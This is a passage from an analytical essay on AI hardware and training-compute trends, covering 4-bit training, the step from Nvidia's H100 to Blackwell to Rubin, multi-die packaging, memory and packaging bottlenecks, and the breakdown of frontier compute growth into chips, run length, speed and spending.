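The loss gap depends heavily on the method. In *Format-Aware Fusion*, the worst 4-bit method's gap was more than seven times as large as the best's. But none of these methods eliminated the gap, and most of the runs were much shorter than frontier training runs.

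Even a 1% gap in loss matters, because reducing loss takes a lot of compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, then making up a 0.4% gap would take about 9% more compute, a 1% gap about 24% more, and a 1.5% gap nearly 40% more. The 1.5% gap would cancel the 12-billion-parameter run's 1.35-fold speedup over FP8. The value of 4-bit training therefore depends on whether the gap stays small in the largest runs.

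Zhao and colleagues trained models with 10 to 324 million parameters to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts how loss changes with compute. They found that the gap between FP4 and BF16 shrinks as compute grows but does not disappear. The gap did not decline steadily in their larger models. With evenly spaced values, it was 0.97% at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.85% at 7.9 billion and 1.39% at 124 billion, although the smallest of these models has a different architecture. The fit is encouraging, but the models used for it are far too small to show whether the gap keeps shrinking at the frontier.

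### How many halvings are left

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings. At most two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and a 1-bit number can hold little more than a sign. If each halving doubled speed, the remaining two would increase it by another factor of four.

Going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce memory by less than a factor of four unless the block scales shrank as well. NVFP4 uses half a bit of scale per number, so the total would fall from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of three. Tensor cores would also still have to add up the products in higher precision.

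Nvidia introduced hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and for 4-bit floating point in 2024, which is two halvings in eight years. At that pace, 1-bit arithmetic would arrive in 2032, and this source of growth would then end. A fourfold gain over those eight years would be 19% a year. Frontier developers who still train in 8 bits can move to 4 bits, but the 4-bit results suggest that the gain will be less than twofold.

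I would expect even this to be optimistic, since 4-bit training already needs several corrections and some longer numbers.

Changing how a chip represents numbers can save energy without using fewer bits. For example, a chip that stores numbers as logarithms can multiply them by adding the logarithms. *Rethinking floating point for deep learning* (2018) tested an 8-bit logarithmic design against ordinary 8-bit integers. Each multiplier used 90.9 microwatts less, but each adder used 68.3 microwatts more, which cancelled three quarters of the saving.

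### Speed in a fixed format

Huang's law compares chips using different number formats. The version that Nvidia's chief executive presented in 2024 runs from the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with sparsity, in 2024. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a trend is of little use for predicting the future, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Dividing the gain by four for the format and by two for sparsity leaves about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

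Their own study covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Without sparsity, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or every 1.32 years counting only the best chip of each year. These figures still include one change of format, because Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and the study uses their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Removing a factor of two from the total growth to correct for this would lower the annual rate from 62% to about 56%.

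The slower trend from Epoch AI, 36% a year or a doubling every 2.3 years, mostly describes ordinary arithmetic units, because tensor cores have a separate series. The effect is easy to see in two of Nvidia's chips:

| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units only | 21 | 130 | 33% |
| Tensor cores once available | 21 | 990 | 82% |

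However, Epoch AI doesn't fully separate ordinary units from tensor cores. Its ordinary 16-bit series repeats the tensor-core speeds for the B200 and some AMD chips, which makes the trend steeper than it would be for ordinary units alone.

The choice of chips also affects the trend. Epoch AI counts chips from many manufacturers, including consumer graphics cards and Chinese accelerators, and gives weak new chips as much weight as strong ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues count only Nvidia's data-centre chips. Their trend is closer to what developers of large models could buy, since those developers train on tensor cores. But it includes the jump when tensor cores arrived, so extending it into the future assumes that Nvidia will find an equally good improvement.

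Starting with the first tensor cores avoids both problems, because the number format stays fixed and the chips at both ends have tensor cores. From the V100 in June 2017 to the B300 in August 2025, dense 16-bit speed rose from 125 trillion to 2,500 trillion operations a second. This 20-fold gain works out to 44% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. The B300 has two dies, so growth per die was only 33% a year.

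In Epoch AI's 2023 data, transistors per chip doubled every 2.89 years, while die area rose only slightly and clock speed showed no significant change. The log shares below compare each speed trend with that transistor growth rate, so they are rough where the speed trend comes from other chips or years.

| Speed trend | Doubling time | Log share of transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, mixed formats | 0.8 years | 28% |
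| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 1.43 years | 49% |
| V100 to B300, 16-bit tensor cores | 1.9 years | 65% |
| Epoch AI's 2023 data, ordinary 32-bit | 2.3 years | 80% |

Transistors explain a smaller share of growth when the trend includes more design changes. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, most of the growth came with more transistors. Smaller transistors may explain less of the growth in future, because chipmakers can also raise the transistor count by adding a second die.

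Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured what came with the higher speeds:

| Growth per year | All 102 GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 69% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 9% |

The price trends are not adjusted for inflation, and they omit about a third of the GPUs because the researchers found no reliable launch price for them. The power trend for all GPUs is low partly because many are cards for standard server slots, which supply about 300 watts. The power of the best chips rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

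Memory bandwidth has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed, and shorter numbers do not close the gap. Halving the bits lets memory deliver twice as many numbers a second, but the chip can also do twice as many operations a second. On the B300, FP4 widens the gap because its arithmetic is three times as fast as FP8, while memory delivers only twice as many numbers.

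## Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin: more silicon in each package

Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 in 2024 is close to a natural experiment, because Nvidia changed the GPU's design and size but hardly changed the process node. TSMC makes the H100 on a process called 4N and the B200 on 4NP, which Smith (2024) describes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* as a higher-performing version of 4N. Smith concludes that the gains had to come from better design and more silicon. In 2026 Nvidia moved to a 3 nm node with its next GPU, Rubin, but kept two compute dies in each package, so comparing Rubin with the B200 helps to show what a new node adds.

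The speeds in the table are for dense arithmetic, without Nvidia's doubling for sparsity. They come from Nvidia's H100 page, its table of eight-GPU servers and its specifications for Rubin. The die areas come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a set of slides from two Nvidia engineers. The B200's power comes from Smith, and Rubin's comes from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

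| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
| Node | TSMC 4N | TSMC 4NP | TSMC 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Area of compute dies | 814 mm² | over 1,600 mm² | two dies near the reticle limit |
| Power | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
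| BF16, trillion operations a second | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | none | 9,000 | 35,000 |

### What the second die explains

The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 in both BF16 and FP8. Since it has two compute dies instead of one, each die is 14% faster than the H100's. On a log scale, the second die accounts for 84% of the gain.

Two H100s together perform 1,980 trillion BF16 operations a second, draw 1,400 watts and read 6.7 terabytes a second from memory. One B200 is 14% faster than the pair, has 19% more memory bandwidth and uses 29% less power.

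Transistor density rose by 23 to 32% even though the node stayed almost the same. Each B200 die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100's, on about the same area. The density figure is a range because the die's exact area is unpublished, though it must lie between 800 mm² and the reticle limit of 858 mm². Some of the increase may come from 4NP, and some from tighter layout or a different mix of circuits. The table applies the product from the first section to the BF16 gain.

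| Factor | H100 to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 1.97–2.11× | 82–91% |
| Transistor density | 1.23–1.32× | 25–34% |
| Operations per transistor per second | 0.87× | −16% |

The last factor fell because BF16 arithmetic does not use all the added transistors. Tirumala and Wong list several new features that need silicon, including circuits for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, a decompression engine and the link between the dies.

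Developers who can use 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones get a further doubling in speed. The B200's FP4 speed is 4.5 times the H100's FP8 speed. The second die and the shorter format each contribute a factor of two, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.14.

### Why efficiency rose more than speed per die

BF16 speed per watt rose 1.59-fold from the H100 to the B200, much more than the 1.14-fold gain in speed per die. Most of the difference comes from running each die at lower power. The B200's two dies share 1,000 watts, or 500 watts each, compared with 700 watts for the H100's single die. A chip that runs a little slower can use a lower voltage, which saves energy each time a transistor switches.

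Different versions of the two chips show how much this matters. Smith estimates the power of the GB200, which pairs two Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, by assuming that the CPU draws 300 watts. The B100 figures come from Nvidia's 2024 announcement.

| Version | Compute dies | Power | BF16, trillion operations a second | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1 | 700 W | 990 | 1.4 |
| H100 NVL | 1 | up to 400 W | 835 | 2.1 |
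| B100 | 2 | 700 W | 1,800 | 2.6 |
| B200 | 2 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2 | about 1,200 W | 2,500 | 2.1 |

The H100 NVL uses the same node and chip design as the standard H100, but its peak speed per watt is 1.5 times as high, a gain nearly as large as the B200's. Peak figures overstate the efficiency of low-power versions, however, because a chip with a tight power limit spends less time at its peak clock. In the application tests in Nvidia's H100 white paper, a 350-watt version had only 1.3 times the performance per watt of the standard chip.

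A B100 has about 1.8 times the peak speed of an H100 at the same 700 watts. It is made on almost the same node but uses twice as much silicon. Manufacturers can therefore save power by using more silicon and running it more slowly at a lower voltage. This has a limit, because transistors stop switching reliably if the voltage falls too far.

### Getting past the reticle limit

Nvidia added a second die because the reticle limit of 26 by 33 mm left almost no room to enlarge the first. The V100's die was already 815 mm² in 2017. The A100's was 826 mm² and the H100's was 814 mm², so single dies had stopped growing years before the B200.

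Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia still makes each die as large as possible because signals within a die travel over the densest wiring, with the shortest delays and the least energy. Splitting a processor into two dies puts some of that traffic on slower connections, and advanced packaging is designed to keep this loss small.

TSMC's method is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them over short distances (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). An ordinary circuit board cannot fit enough wires between the parts. The interposer can be larger than a reticle because its wiring is coarse enough for TSMC to join several exposures. For the largest packages, TSMC replaces the continuous sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges where the dies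 meet.

The link between the B200's two dies carries 10 terabytes a second, 5 in each direction. Each die's four memory stacks supply a total of 4 terabytes a second, so one die can read the other's memory as fast as that memory can deliver data. This helps software treat the pair as a single GPU. Separate B200 packages exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink at only 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions.

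Packaging also determines how much memory a processor can use, because high-bandwidth memory needs thousands of short wires to the processor and so has to sit right beside it. The H100 uses five stacks of this memory and the B200 uses eight, which raises bandwidth by a factor of 1.6. Faster signalling raises it by another factor of 1.5, for a total increase of 2.4-fold. BF16 speed rose slightly less, so the B200 did not worsen the imbalance between arithmetic and memory in a fixed number format.

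### Rubin and the 3 nm node

Chu and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB200, the fastest version of the original Blackwell GPU. They attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in FP4 to more processing blocks, twice as much arithmetic per block and a 25% faster clock. The table compares this step with the previous one. The H100's clock speed, about 1.83 GHz, is calculated from its peak speed and the number of operations per block given by Tirumala and Wong.

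| Factor | H100 to GB200, BF16 or FP8 | GB200 to Rubin, BF16 | GB200 to Rubin, FP8 or FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| Processing blocks per die | 0.61× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Operations per block per cycle | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.04× | 1.14× | 1.25× |
| Total | 2.5× | 1.6× | 3.5× |

From Hopper to Blackwell, Nvidia put fewer but wider blocks on each die, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. From Blackwell to Rubin, it widened the blocks only for short number formats. Chu and colleagues see this as a bet that most training and inference will move to FP8 and FP4. Rubin's BF16 peak is also a little lower than its blocks and clock imply. It corresponds to a clock of about 2.2 GHz instead of 2.38 GHz, perhaps because 16-bit arithmetic takes more power per operation.

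From Blackwell to Rubin, the number of transistors and BF16 speed both rose 1.6-fold, while the number of compute dies stayed at two. If the new node supplied all the extra transistors, higher density would account for the whole BF16 gain and, on a log scale, 38% of the FP8 and FP4 gain. These shares are upper limits.

First, Rubin contains more silicon than its two compute dies. Nvidia moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, estimated that this could free 20 to 30% of the area for arithmetic. If the processing blocks gained 20 to 30% more room, the 1.4-fold rise in their number would have needed only 8 to 17% more blocks per square millimetre. The true density gain must be larger, because each block also contains more FP8 and FP4 circuits than before.

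On-chip memory hardly shrinks at 3 nm, as Patel and colleagues note. TSMC's advertised 1.6-fold density gain from N5 to N3E applies only to logic, so a chip with large memories should gain less. Part of Rubin's 1.6-fold rise in transistors therefore probably comes from the added dies. Nvidia has not published the areas needed to separate their contribution from that of smaller transistors.

It is just as hard to tell how much of the 25% increase in clock speed comes from smaller transistors. TSMC advertises about 20% more speed at the same power for moving from N5 to N3E, which would explain most of the increase. But Nvidia also raised the power limit from about 1,200 watts to as much as 2,300.

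On paper, the new node brought no improvement in BF16 speed per watt. Rubin performs 1.7 trillion operations a second per watt at 2,300 watts, compared with 2.1 trillion for the GB200. At the 1,800-watt setting Nvidia also offers, Rubin would reach only 2.2 trillion even if it kept its full peak speed. In FP4, speed per watt rises from 8.3 trillion for the GB200 to 15 trillion for Rubin at 2,300 watts, a 1.8-fold gain that comes with the doubled arithmetic for short formats. The power limit covers the heaviest load a chip might run, so actual BF16 training may use less than 2,300 watts.

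Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the B200 to Rubin with the same number of memory stacks. Nvidia attributes much of this to HBM4, a new generation of memory with twice as many data connections per stack. Capacity stayed at the 288 gigabytes of the B300, the later version of Blackwell, and Patel and colleagues report the same density per memory layer. The bandwidth gain came from wider and faster connections, not smaller memory cells.

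From the H100 to Rubin, BF16 speed rose fourfold in about four years, or 42% a year. Using two compute dies instead of one accounts for half of that on a log scale. The other half coincided with a 2.1-fold rise in transistors per compute die, including those on Rubin's communication dies. FP8 speed rose 8.8-fold, so measuring in FP8 instead of BF16 more than doubles the apparent progress.

### Sparse speeds and the changing meaning of "GPU"

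Nvidia's specifications mix dense and sparse speeds, sometimes on the same page. Its server page lists 36,000 trillion BF16 operations a second for eight B200s with sparsity, and 32,000 trillion for eight Rubin GPUs without it. Halving the B200 figure gives a dense speed of 18,000 trillion, which makes Rubin 1.8 times as fast.

It is easier to overstate the gain from smaller transistors than to understate it. The GB200's advertised 20,000 trillion operations a second is 20 times the H100's dense BF16 speed, but a factor of two comes from sparsity and a factor of four from the change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. The second die accounts for a factor of two in the remaining 2.5.

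Rubin has two FP4 figures, 35,000 trillion for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. The higher figure depends on circuits that detect and skip zeros in the data as it passes through. Unlike 2:4 sparsity, this does not force half of the weights to be zero, so it should not reduce accuracy. But the speedup depends on how many zeros the data contains, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will work well. Nvidia claims a fivefold gain over Blackwell by comparing the 50,000 figure with Blackwell's dense figure of 10,000, but the gain is 3.5-fold when both figures are dense.

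Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU. With Blackwell, it counted a package with two compute dies as one GPU. In March 2025 it announced that it would count each die separately from Rubin onwards, so a rack with 72 packages became the "NVL144". In late December it went back to counting packages and renamed the rack "NVL72". Counting dies would have halved Rubin's speed per GPU without any change to the hardware. Speed per compute die doesn't depend on how Nvidia counts GPUs, but the comparison is somewhat generous to Rubin, which has separate communication dies.

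These choices affect how to interpret Nvidia's projection that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. Faster dense FP4 arithmetic accounts for a factor of 3.5, and faster memory and networking could account for the rest. A developer limited by BF16 arithmetic would still need about 63% as many GPUs. Each Rubin GPU also draws up to 1.9 times as much power, so a quarter as many would use about half as much power in total.

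### From two dies to a whole wafer

TSMC plans packages much larger than Rubin's. It measures their size in reticles, counting the whole interposer, including the memory stacks, and not just the processors. The table combines reports of these plans from TrendForce (2026), Tom's Hardware, SemiWiki and t.media.

| Year | Size in reticles | Approximate area | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² | up to 12 |
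| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 mm² | 12 or more |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 mm² | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,000 mm² | 24 |
| 2029, System-on-Wafer | over 40 | over 34,000 mm² | equivalent of 64 |

The 5.5-reticle version is in volume production, and TSMC reports that more than 98% of the packages work. High yields are essential because a failed package can waste several good processors and all their memory. TSMC recently added the 14-reticle version to its plans. When TrendForce (2025) reported on them a year earlier, the largest CoWoS package was the 9.5-reticle one for 2027. System-on-Wafer would cover about half of a standard 300 mm wafer.

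Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB-T, connects dies through small silicon bridges. SemiAnalysis considers it the most credible rival for large AI packages and expects Google to use it in a future chip. EMIB-T's yields were about 90% in May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, well below TSMC's.

The 14-reticle package should hold about ten large compute dies. Going from two dies in 2024 to ten in 2028 would raise speed per package fivefold, or 50% a year, even if each die got no faster. That is more than the 44% annual growth in Nvidia's 16-bit tensor-core speed between the V100 and the B300. Speed per package could therefore rise steadily for years after transistors stopped improving.

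### What more silicon costs

A larger package does not make computing cheaper the way a denser chip once did, because ten dies need ten times as much wafer area as one, plus memory to supply them with data. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra four compute dies instead of Rubin's two and 16 memory stacks instead of eight, for exactly twice the FP4 speed.

Power also rises with the number of compute dies. A package with ten would draw 5,000 watts at the B200's 500 watts per die, and 11,500 watts at Rubin's highest setting. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC's 14-reticle packages to need exotic cooling. Running the dies more slowly would reduce power, as with the B100, but the owner would get less computing from each expensive die.

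In the formula for training compute, a larger package mostly shifts growth from the number of chips to the speed of each chip. Buyers still benefit, because dies in one package exchange data faster and with less energy than dies in separate packages. This can raise utilisation in large training runs, up to a limit.

Logic dies are a surprisingly small part of what an AI chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimated component costs for the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design:

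| Share of component cost | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | about 10% |

The estimates are uncertain. If all the component costs vary at once, memory's share in late 2025 could be from 54 to 73% and logic's from 9 to 19%, but memory is the largest cost throughout that range. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200, which is itself an H100 with more memory.

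Because logic is such a small share of the chip's cost, a new node can pay off even if transistors get no cheaper. If density rises 1.6-fold at a flat cost per transistor, a die of the same size costs 1.6 times as much, but the whole chip costs only 8% more. Getting the extra transistors by adding another package would also mean buying another set of memory. The new node's advantage shrinks if the denser die needs faster memory, as Rubin's does.

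### Packaging, then memory, then wafers

In 2025, packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips more than the supply of transistors did. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic, meaning wafers from 3 to 5 nm nodes. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the remaining advanced logic. AI companies could outbid the makers of those products for wafers, but more packaging or memory required new factories.

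The estimates use inferred chip sales and wafer prices because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Still, the gap between 90% and 12% is far too large for errors in those inputs to explain.

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. By late 2025 the four designers' share of CoWoS had fallen to 80–85%. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027.

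Memory became the main bottleneck during 2025. In its May 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that all three major suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out, and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

The strain also shows in Rubin's specifications. Nvidia had announced 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which required memory much faster than the industry standard. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that suppliers were struggling to reach that speed and expected the first chips to get closer to 20. By October, Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin rack listed 19.2, about 13% less than announced.

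Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint as Rubin and other AI chips move to 3 nm. The four designers used 12% of that supply in 2025. If their use doubled every year, it would equal the entire 2025 supply in about three years. To add capacity, TSMC plans five new factories for 2026 and 70% annual growth in 2 nm production from 2026 to 2028.

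## Frontier training runs: more chips, longer runs and better chips

Since 2018, almost three quarters of the growth in frontier training compute, measured on a log scale, has come from using more chips and training for longer. The rest has come from faster chips. Smaller transistors can account for only part of that, because shorter number formats and larger packages also make chips faster.

### Number of chips, training time and chip speed

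Epoch AI collected details of frontier models (those in the top ten by training compute) published since 2018. For each one it looked for the chip's peak speed, the number of chips and the length of the run. It then plotted the logarithm of each quantity against publication date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a log scale means growth by the same factor every year, and the slope gives that factor.

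A few unusual models could tilt such a line. Epoch AI tested for this with a bootstrap. It drew models at random from its list, allowing repeats, and refitted the lines. It did this 500 times. The middle 80% of the results lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
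| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

For chip speed, the log share is 0.344 / 1.294, or 27%, using the sum of the three logarithms as the total.

The three factors multiply to 3.65× a year, below the direct trend of 4.17×. Developers often publish some of these details but not others, so each growth rate is estimated from a different set of models. For the models with all three details, the product of the factors grew 4.27× a year, which is not significantly different from the direct trend. Rising utilisation, which Epoch AI left out of the calculation, may also have contributed about 7% of the growth.

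The results change little if Epoch AI uses the top five or top fifteen models instead, although among the top five the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. The starting year matters more for chip speed, which grows 1.6× a year if the data begin in 2017.

Data on computing clusters support the overall result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The total 16-bit speed of these systems grew 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's figures for frontier models imply nearly the same growth, 2.4× a year (1.69 × 1.41).

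The two studies divide that growth differently. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year. With those figures and Epoch AI's 1.53× for training time, chip speed would account for 34% of the growth on a log scale instead of 27%. Chip speed also grew faster in leading systems than across AI chips in general (1.38× a year for 16-bit speed), probably because the owners of the largest systems buy the best chips.

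Chip speed here covers much more than smaller transistors. Epoch AI usually takes a chip's peak speed in the number format the developer trained with. If the format is unknown, it uses 16-bit tensor-core speed for chips that have tensor cores. The 1.41× figure therefore includes the gains from tensor cores, larger dies and the move from 32-bit to shorter numbers.

### Why runs will stop getting longer

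Training time cannot keep growing as it has. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training runs became 1.4× longer each year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. At that rate, runs will reach their maximum worthwhile length around May 2027.

If a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date, starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the developer to older chips and less efficient training methods. This tradeoff limits how long a training run can usefully be. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make training 3× as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year. Waiting a year would then make each month of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive.

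For a run of L years, the amount achieved by the deadline is proportional to:

L / 4.05^L

This is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, or 0.715 years, which gives Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. A six-month run and a twelve-month run would each achieve about 94% as much as a run of the ideal length, while an eighteen-month run would achieve only 70%. Developers therefore get most of the benefit of longer runs before they reach the limit.

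The date is uncertain because the rates of progress are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit, and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date when training runs reach it. The calculation leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI believes developers can add newly bought chips during a run. If developers could also adopt better algorithms partway through, they would have less reason to wait, so longer runs would make sense.

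If training compute is growing 5× a year and runs stop getting longer, growth will fall to about 3.6× a year, because longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites. They have already sped up construction. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3× a year, well above the 2.4× a year that more and faster chips contributed to training runs in the data since 2018. But a developer rarely has to devote a whole data centre to one run, so growth in the largest sites may not carry over fully to training compute.

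### The same growth measured in money

Another way to divide the growth is to ask how much more developers spend and how much more computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI's dashboard gave three annual rates in November 2026:

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5× |
| Training cost | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, which is close to 5 and within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the compute trend. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 76% of the product and better price-performance for 24%.

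Spending in this version includes more chips, longer runs and higher chip prices. In the data since 2018, the number of chips and training time together grew 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6× a year. Nvidia's launch prices rose about 15% a year, which would raise cost growth to 3.0× a year. The dashboard's figure of 3.5× is higher at least partly because it covers a period when training compute grew faster.

Comparing two models gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020 and that xAI's Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a 1,600-fold increase. It estimates their training costs at about $2 million and $500 million in 2023 dollars, a 250-fold increase. Compute per dollar therefore rose 6.5-fold in just over five years, or 1.44× a year. This rise accounts for 25% of the growth in training compute on a log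 scale. Because the costs are rounded, the annual gain could be between about 1.3× and 1.5×.

The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the series cover different years. In its analysis of run length, Epoch AI used a longer-term price-performance trend of 1.35× a year, which gives 3.5 × 1.35 = 4.7. Spending growth has probably accelerated, because Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown only 2.4× a year since 2016.

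Developers also spend this money on things other than accelerators, so cheaper accelerators reduce only part of the cost. Fattorini and colleagues estimate that the rest of the server accounts for 15 to 22% of the cost of developing a frontier model, the network between servers for 9 to 13%, and energy for 2 to 6%. Staff are also a major expense.

### What the 49% measures

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar using bit-operations a second, which is operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both come to 15,840 trillion bit-operations a second, so switching to the shorter format does not by itself raise measured performance.

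This greatly affects comparisons between chip generations. Epoch AI also reports that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That figure is consistent with comparing the H100's 8-bit speed to the P100's 16-bit speed, with the H100 costing six times as much. Measured in bit-operations, the gain would be about half as large.

To calculate the trend, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. The data cover 24 kinds of chip, and chips that buyers spent more on count for more. The 90% interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%.

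The growth trend still gives some credit for short number formats. Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so it performs 1.5 times as many bit-operations in FP4. Epoch AI says the GB300 version has about 200 times the P100's performance, which matches only its FP4 speed. Using the chip's 8-bit speed instead lowers the growth from 49% to about 40% a year. The recalculated figures also imply that the computing capacity sold rose 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, the same as Epoch AI's separate estimate. The 40% figure is therefore better for a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, and multiplying this 1.4-fold growth by the 3.5-fold growth in cost gives 4.9-fold growth.

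Bit-operations can also understate the gain in training compute, which is measured in operations regardless of how many bits each number has. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training got twice as many operations from the same number of bit-operations. Spread over five years, that doubling would add about 15% a year to compute per dollar.

#### Why the trend jumps

Performance per dollar hardly changed until buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The averages below come from Epoch AI's quarterly figures and are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

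| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

A new chip raises average performance per dollar only as buyers move their spending to it. The average grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. A trend fitted to one such jump is a poor guide to the long-run rate. The next jump should come when Rubin makes up a large part of sales.

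Blackwell uses nearly the same process node as the H100, so smaller transistors explain little of the jump. Buyers paid roughly 40% more for a GB200 than for an H100 in 2025 and got about 2.5 times the performance, mainly because the GB200 has a second compute die. The extra silicon and memory also raised Nvidia's costs.

### Margins as a source of price-performance

Chip makers can improve price-performance without changing the chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, an H100 offered 25% more performance per inflation-adjusted dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, a gain of about 8% a year. Its estimated price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation had reduced the value of each dollar.

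Large buyers can also avoid Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own chips, as Google does with its TPUs. Epoch AI finds that Amazon's Trainium2 delivers more than four times the performance per dollar of an H100, counting only what Amazon pays its manufacturing partners. Outside customers who rent these chips would also pay Amazon's or Google's margin.

The difference between chip prices and component costs gives a rough idea of how much room there is. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, 3.7 times the roughly $53 billion it estimates for the components used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Not all of the difference is profit, because it also covers research, software and other costs. The spending figure also includes some chips from other designers, and companies may buy components well before they sell the finished product.

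If competition reduced that ratio from 3.7 to 2 over five years, performance per dollar would rise 13% a year with the same hardware. This is comparable to the gain from new process nodes, but it can happen only once. Performance per dollar can also fall while the chips stay the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was short.

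### Spending and chip sales

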